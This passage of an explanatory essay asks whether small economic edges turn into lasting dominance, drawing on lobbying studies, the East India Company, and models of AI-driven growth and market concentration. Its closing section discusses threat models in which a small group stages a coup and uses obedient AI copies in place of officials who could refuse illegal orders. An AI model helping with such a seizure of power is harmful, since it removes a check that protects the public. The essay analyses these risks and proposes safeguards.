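| Extra campaign donations per half-year | $3,900–$4,500 | $9,400–$11,100 |
| Increase in the chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 points | about 7 points |

The extra lobbying came to roughly 15–35% of what merging firms usually spent. The effects were stronger for large firms and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. The results for donations were weaker and not always statistically significant. Lobbying barely rose in the six months before a merger, so firms were probably not just trying to get the deal approved. Once a company had set up its own lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

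This is good evidence that firms seek more political influence after they merge, but it doesn't show whether they get it, because the study measured spending and not changes in the law. The extra $140,000 is also tiny for firms of this size, about 0.002% of the merging firms' average annual revenue of about $6 billion. Cowgill and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no strong link between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying.

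### Customers who vote

Firms may not need to spend much on lobbying if their customers will defend them. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) models a firm that chooses its technology before voters decide whether to regulate it.

Suppose production causes pollution that costs each person $4. With one technology, a ban on the pollution would raise the product's price by $2, so even the firm's customers would vote for it. But the firm could choose a technology that relies much more heavily on polluting, and then the ban would raise the price by $7. A customer would gain $4 from cleaner air but pay $7 more for the product, so the ban would fail if most voters were customers.

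The second technology may be less profitable in itself, so the firm needs a wide enough margin to afford it. The firm also needs enough customers to block a majority, and it must be able to pass the cost of regulation on to them. A firm with 60% of the market might manage this, but one with 10% can't. A growing market share can therefore give a firm political power even if it bribes and persuades nobody, and limits on campaign spending wouldn't prevent that.

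The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Gratton and Lee quote Uber's former head of public policy as saying that the company "weaponized" its customers against regulators. The remedies Gratton and Lee propose make it harder for voters to reverse their decisions later, for example by requiring more than a simple majority to repeal a rule. An independent regulator would help only if a simple majority couldn't overrule it.

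### Donors who disagree and states that hit back

Renaissance's leaders put trading gains into politics on a much larger scale. Simons gave $27 million in support of Clinton in 2016, enough to pay for more than 190 years of the extra lobbying that follows a typical merger. Mercer gave a similar amount to Republicans, so their donations partly offset each other.

The two men did, however, share an interest in how Medallion's profits were taxed. Medallion had used contracts with banks, known as basket options, to treat profits from very short trades as long-term gains, which are taxed less. A Senate committee criticised the practice in 2014. The dispute with the tax authority continued under presidents of both parties, including the one Mercer had backed. In 2021, Simons, Mercer and other insiders agreed to pay about $7 billion in tax, interest and penalties. Having prominent donors on both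 sides didn't spare them from paying, although they had the use of the money for years.

Large firms also face wealthy opponents. In 2010, American retailers wanted Congress to limit the fees that shops pay when customers use debit cards, and banks opposed the limit. The retailers won, and the average fee for large banks' cards fell from about 44 cents to 24 cents. Donations don't guarantee political loyalty. Standard Oil's executives gave more than $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign, but his government sued the company two years later, after years of hostile reporting had made it deeply unpopular.

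But rivalry between firms protects the public only where the firms' interests conflict. Banks and retailers fought over card fees because one side's gain was the other's loss. Both may want lower taxes on profits or weaker competition law, and the people who would lose out are much harder to organise.

States can act far faster than American courts do if they are willing to use their full power. China's competition regulator announced an investigation of the online retailer Alibaba in December 2020, weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion less than four months later. No large American case has ended that quickly. The Chinese government could act this fast because it faced little resistance from courts, and a government in that position can protect companies it favours just as easily as it can punish its critics.

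### A company with an army

The East India Company is the hardest case for the view that states always keep power over companies, because it had its own army. William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019) puts that army at 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's. The Company could also win over politicians by lobbying, by bribery, and by giving their relatives some of its thousands of well-paid jobs.

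Yet Parliament took away the Company's independence in stages, starting in 1773, when a financial crisis forced the Company to ask for a £1.4 million loan and the government attached conditions. In 1783, the House of Commons passed a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company's supporters lobbied against it, and King George III pressed the Lords to reject it, then dismissed the government that had proposed it. William Pitt's new government passed a milder law in 1784, which let the directors keep handing out jobs but still gave a government board control of the Company's political decisions.

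In 1857, most of the Indian soldiers in the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled. Parliament responded the next year by transferring the Company's territories and troops to the Crown. The Company resisted with a petition drafted by one of its officials, the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Thousands of its European soldiers later protested the terms of their transfer rather than the transfer itself, and many went home.

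The East India Company didn't fight, because the people it would have needed were British. Its shareholders and directors lived and owned property in Britain, its officers were unlikely to fire on the British army, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between London and India. Its right to rule also rested on a charter that Parliament could change.

So the Company's power was reversible, but reversing it took 93 years from the time the Company gained the right to tax Bengal, and the last step followed a large outside shock. Shareholders kept receiving a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% until 1874. Taking power from a dominant actor also doesn't necessarily return it to the people who lost it. In India, another foreign ruler replaced the Company and stayed until 1947.

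### When no correction is left

Whether these means of correction fail depends less on market share than on three kinds of control.

One is control of an input that nobody can replace. AT&T's local lines were such an input in the 1970s. Today the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and a rival would probably need many years to copy them. But ASML can't turn this into power over the Dutch government, which decides where it may export its best machines. An irreplaceable input makes dominance irreversible only if the state can't seize it, regulate it or do without it for long enough to build another.

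Controlling succession lets dominant people and groups keep power they would otherwise lose over time. Most rulers and founders eventually retire, lose an election or die, and their successors are often less able or less ruthless. The Medici dukes lasted until 1737, when the last of them died without an heir. Venice's leading families did better by making membership of the Great Council hereditary for a whole class, so no single death could threaten their power. A company can do something similar on a smaller scale. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but holds most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him.

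Control of enforcement is the most serious form of capture, because every other remedy depends on enforcement. A law against monopoly is useless if the dominant firm chooses the prosecutors, or if police and soldiers ignore the courts. Such control can begin without a coup. In 2025, the US Justice Department settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of a competitor, Juniper, and then fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said that well-connected lobbyists had corrupted the process, which the department denied. Even if Alford was right, one favourable settlement does not give a firm control of enforcement, because judges, the states and the next administration can still act.

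Nobody has yet been able to hold such control alone, because rulers need soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom can refuse to obey. The East India Company's officers, for example, would probably have refused if it had ordered them to fight Britain. Someone who owned machines that could do those jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate, which is why some researchers worry about AI-enabled seizures of power.

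## Does AI make a small edge more likely to become permanent?

Machines that obey their owner would matter most at the last step, when a dominant actor tries to stop others from correcting it. AI could also strengthen the earlier steps, because it lets one actor apply the same judgement to far more decisions and might speed up economic growth so much that an early lead widens by itself. But rivals can usually buy the same AI, and so far they have tended to catch up within months.

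### One judgement, many decisions

A skilled negotiator can attend only one meeting at a time and may leave for a competitor. A firm can use as many copies of an AI model as its computers can run, and put them to work on purchasing, pricing and legal work at once. That could help the company whose 50 comparable lawsuits a year were too few for its edge to show, because the same model could also handle its thousands of purchase orders.

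But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't average out. A firm that uses one model for every decision may decide better on average and still be more exposed to a single error.

The larger effect may be on the size of firms. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much useful knowledge, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what customers want, is local and hard to pass on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this objection. Sales records and sensors now capture much of what only the shopkeeper used to know, and AI can process far more of it than head-office staff can.

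They model a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as those of a café chain. Central ownership is sure to create more value than local ownership if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *λ* is how many times as much a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés, *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of, and *α* is the share of a café's value that its manager could achieve alone. In a chain of 100 cafés with an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

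Some chains centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions will remain better in some cases, such as rare situations with little data or emergencies that can't wait for a distant computer. Laws may also require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

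This is a good argument for why chains might replace more independent cafés, but not for why one chain would outgrow the others, since they can centralise too. An industry could become much more concentrated while its leaders kept changing, as American industries did between 1970 and 2000.

### When the biggest economy grows fastest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country could become dominant without better judgement than its rivals. Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep their shares of world output. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger.

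In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy produces 60 units and grows at 6% a year, while another produces 40 and grows at 4%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

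Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it must fail at some point. Whether the leader reaches 98% before the formula fails depends on how fast an economy can physically grow.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

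Davidson takes most seriously the objection that a country that is behind can copy inventions the leader had to discover. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have good reason to help German factories build better robots, for example. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

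In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects far fewer leaks once AI does the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That secrecy might protect the research, but anyone who buys a robot can still take it apart to learn how it was built.

Past technology has spread very unevenly. Income per head in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). But slow copying by poor countries didn't give Britain lasting dominance over rivals that could copy quickly. The United States and Germany had both overtaken it in manufacturing by 1914.

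A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something scarce. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it could only be captured in space. Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output might claim about 90% of the solar system's energy. Other countries could later match its technology and still have little energy to use it with.

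All of this depends on very fast growth, which most economists don't expect. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet on whether US output per head will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average only if its probability is above 20%. Even at 15% growth, output would take five years to double, while Davidson's argument depends on it doubling every couple of years.

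### A lead that feeds itself

The most detailed model of such a lead is in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". A *decisive economic advantage* is a less extreme lead, in which the leader's advantages feed on each other until its rival has no realistic way to restore the balance in time, short of a large outside shock. The term describes economic strength, whether or not the leader uses it to dominate anyone.

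In the model, two groups of countries compete. Let *x* be the gap between them in the quality of their AI, and *z* the gap in how widely their economies use it, both measured in logarithms. Once the initial head start has ended, and while computer hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = *λₓx* + *βz*
change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ_z z*.

The leader learns from using AI widely, at a rate *β*, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate *ρ*. Both *λ*s are normally negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader's use of AI approaches saturation. With both negative, the gaps widen if

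*βρ* > *λₓλ_z*.

To see why, we can hold the usage gap *z* fixed. The quality gap then settles where learning balances copying, at *x* = *βz*/|*λₓ*|. That quality gap adds *ρβz*/|*λₓ*| to the usage gap each year, while saturation removes |*λ_z*|*z*. The usage gap grows if the amount added is larger than the amount removed.

If *λₓ* is positive, the quality gap widens without any such condition, because better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower.

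The condition changes when hardware is scarce. The leader can't run more AI than its chips and power stations allow, so it has to turn extra income into hardware before it can use more AI and learn from it. Let *μ* be the strength of this reinvestment, and *λₕ* the rate at which a hardware gap would otherwise close. In the usual case, where both *λₓ* and *λₕ* + *μ* are negative, the gaps widen if

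*βμ* > *λₓ*(*λₕ* + *μ*).

In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, the "development flywheel", learning and wider use are very strong, at 0.9 each, and every gap would otherwise close at 0.2 a year. In another, the "stable gap", learning is 0.2, the effect of quality on use is 0.4, and gaps close at 0.15. Putting these numbers into the two conditions gives the following results.

| Scenario | With plentiful hardware | With scarce hardware |
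|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, so the gaps widen | 0.09 > 0.02, so the gaps widen |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the gaps widen | 0.01 < 0.015, so the gaps close |

The "stable gap" is therefore stable only while hardware is scarce. Even then it halves about every 32 years, which is slow enough to look permanent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. If chips became plentiful, the same gap would instead double about every five years.

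With plentiful hardware, the flywheel's gaps double about once a year. These gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower. A 10% lead becomes 21-fold after five doublings and nearly 450-fold after six. A constant difference in growth rates would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount each year, but here that difference also compounds. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the follower fell further behind, the lead could level off at a very large but finite size.

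### What 4,000 simulated races can tell us

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races of 20 years each. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The follower tends to catch up | 21% |
| The lead tends to widen, but stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

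If two economies started out equal and one's income grew to 100 times the other's, the richer one would have 99% of their combined income. In the middle group, the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years, and few people would call that lead decisive.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving AI, meaning a positive *λₓ*. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and only 2 through the flywheel of wider use and learning. The flywheel alone seldom produces so large a gap because growing use of AI soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

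These shares depend on the range of *λₓ* that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the simulations had self-improvement built in, which is enough to make the lead widen in this model. Roughly 78% of those simulations reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the 1,500 or so without self-improvement. In more than half of the simulations without self-improvement, the follower tended to catch up.

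So the results depend mostly on whether AI will speed up AI research faster than rivals can copy the results. The top value of 0.50 comes from several assumptions. AI software now improves by about 1.4 natural-log units a year, doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after rivals copy what they can. Quadrupling the rate adds three times the current rate, so the calculation is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53. If only a tenth of the lead remained, the figure would be 0.21.

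A longer head start made a very large gap more likely, but had little effect on whether the lead widened. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. The share in which the follower tended to catch up stayed close to 20%.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of measures to restrict the leader's chips, learning and investment prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but only 12% of cases with it. The 93% is based on just over 80 simulations.

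The model leaves out alliances, most trade between the two sides, and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It describes groups of countries. A company's position is different because its rivals can often buy from the same suppliers.

### Rivals can buy the same model

An edge depends on what rivals have. If an AI agent helps a wholesaler buy its stock for 1% less, other wholesalers can subscribe to the same agent, and the suppliers can get one too. In Anthropic's negotiation experiment, people with the stronger model gained an advantage because others had a weaker one.

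An AI company could refuse to sell its best model, but then its rivals would use the next best. Some alternatives are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match the best earlier scores of closed models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

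Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models become able to do tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models do. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the gap reopens whenever a company releases a better closed model. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in this comparison, but its estimate of the lag is close to Raschka's.

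According to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, recent open models can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If that continues, AI models could become a commodity, sold mainly on price.

Open models can also cost less. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a test index, at 60% of the price. If the cost of reaching a given score also fell tenfold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000 in a year. Lower prices would help the leader too, but they would let a small rival buy abilities that only a rich firm could afford the year before.

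A short lead can still produce a lasting edge if AI keeps improving and the leader always stays ahead. Suppose a year of AI progress adds 2 percentage points to a firm's annual growth. A firm whose AI is always three months ahead of its rivals' grows half a point faster each year, and needs about 920 years to go from a 1% share to 50%. If a year of progress adds 20 points, the firm grows 5 points faster and needs about 92 years. A three-month lead could matter a lot, but only if AI made firms grow much faster than they do now.

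### Secret models and more computers

Comparisons of released models can understate a developer's private lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so it had the model about seven months before the public did. A delay of that length plus a 93-day lag would put users of open models about ten months behind. In the example where a year of progress adds 20 points to growth, a permanent ten-month lead would raise a firm's share from 1% to 50% in about 28 years, or in about 276 years if a year of progress adds only 2 points.

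A developer that keeps its best model secret gives up the income from selling it and needs another business in which to use it. If it uses the model to trade shares, its own orders will move prices against it, as any other trader's would.

A firm could also get ahead by running more copies of a model that everyone can buy, or by letting each copy work longer on a problem. How much this helps depends on how fast the price of running the model falls. If it drops tenfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the budget can afford the same performance one year later. The richer firm keeps its lead only if it keeps outspending the rival, as in Sytsma's hardware loop. The extra computing also has to be useful, and a thousand copies of a model won't find a thousand times as many good trades.

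Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world this way. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI computing power. It would then have to turn that monopoly into factories, robots and other physical capital before anyone caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion.

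Davidson would bet against doubling that fast soon after human-level AI arrives, and estimates that each doubling would take about a year at first. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. According to a later note to the essay, the scenario is more plausible if a burst of rapid software progress comes first. Davidson still thinks it is unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

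### Does strategy reward superhuman skill?

Even a large lead in intelligence may bring little advantage in some kinds of decision. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that long-range strategy is one of them, because too many people and events affect how a company or country will be doing in ten years. In their view, beyond a certain point even a brilliant forecaster can't do better than a simple rule of thumb.

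They imagine two competing firms, one with an AI chief executive and the other with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the AI-run firm would do much better, because its rival would also have AI help with every task whose results people can check.

As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that running a large firm depends on more than test-taking ability, but companies may also choose executives for their contacts or confidence. We also can't tell from the scores how well a mind far outside the human range would do.

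Results from 2026 fit the argument only loosely. Language models lost money betting on football, and Jane Street's short-term trading did well, by a partner's account, while its longer-term positions lost billions. Neither case tests a strategy that takes years to pay off. AI has also improved a great deal since 2022. Mozilla reports that closed models can now handle tasks that take 8 to 12 hours, but a person can still check a completed task of that length.

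Small edges come from thousands of short-term decisions, such as what to pay for a pallet of paper, rather than from long-range strategy. A firm can measure the results of these decisions within days, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful for this kind of work. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could win through one ingenious plan that nobody else understands, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an actor could win by being slightly better at routine decisions.

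### Do industries that use AI become more concentrated?

If AI were already turning small edges into dominance, you would expect concentration to rise most in industries that adopt it fastest. Tania Babina and colleagues found this pattern in American data for 2010 to 2018. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, reproduced the result but found that the pattern had since disappeared.

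The study measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared it with the sales of listed firms in nearly 90 industries. The table shows the changes associated with a typical difference (one standard deviation) between industries in the growth of AI jobs.

| Change in | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
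| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Markups | +5% | +4% |

The two concentration figures for 2019–2025 are indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate for the leading firm's share is precise enough to make a link as large as the earlier 8 points very unlikely. These are correlations, so they don't show that AI caused the earlier rise. Firms that adopted AI were already larger in 2010, and growing firms have more money to hire AI specialists.

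Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which using AI has a fixed cost, such as reorganising production or training staff. Only large firms can afford it at first, and they gain market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it and win some of that share back. Firooz and colleagues also cite a study by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes that found cheaper computing favoured large firms with a lot of data, while better language models helped smaller ones.

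In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. In a US Census survey, about 18% of firms used it around the end of 2025, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as more firms adopt AI. That forecast is fragile because their model, when fitted to the present economy, gives an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, and the paper is still an incomplete draft. Job advertisements also don't capture firms that only subscribe to an AI service, a practice that has become much more common since 2022.

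Markups have kept rising as AI use has grown. In the model, cheaper AI cuts costs for the firms that use it, and they keep part of the saving as profit. AI could therefore give firms more power over prices even in industries that aren't becoming more concentrated. The data provide little evidence about the companies that make AI, or about what would happen if AI could do all human work.

### Fewer people who can refuse

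AI could do more to make power permanent by weakening political checks than by improving decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways it might weaken those checks. Larger firms have more to spend on lobbying. Companies whose AI answers people's questions can influence what voters know. And if AI makes education less rewarding, people may study less and take less part in politics.

Davidson considers a more direct danger, in which a small group stages a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then block the foreign sales that would help other countries catch up. Political control would come first and economic dominance would follow, as in medieval Venice.

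Replacing officials with copies of one AI would also weaken the check that comes from people refusing illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officials to carry it out, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one AI do those jobs and all respond alike, the chance is 99%. This example exaggerates the difference, because real officials influence each other and a coup can survive some refusals, but the copies would still be a much weaker check.

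The same uniformity could protect people. If a developer reliably trains a model to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse them. This protection depends largely on who can change the model's training and instructions. A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve any change, and could let courts and opposition parties inspect the systems the government uses.

Rivals' access to AI is a weaker safeguard against force than against market dominance. Journalists and opposition parties can download a model three months behind the best and use it to examine government records, but this doesn't give them soldiers or police. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political effects will depend less on centralisation than on whether those in charge remain accountable. Legislatures would need to pass accountability rules while rulers still depend on human cooperation, because a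 ruler who no longer needed it could ignore the rules.
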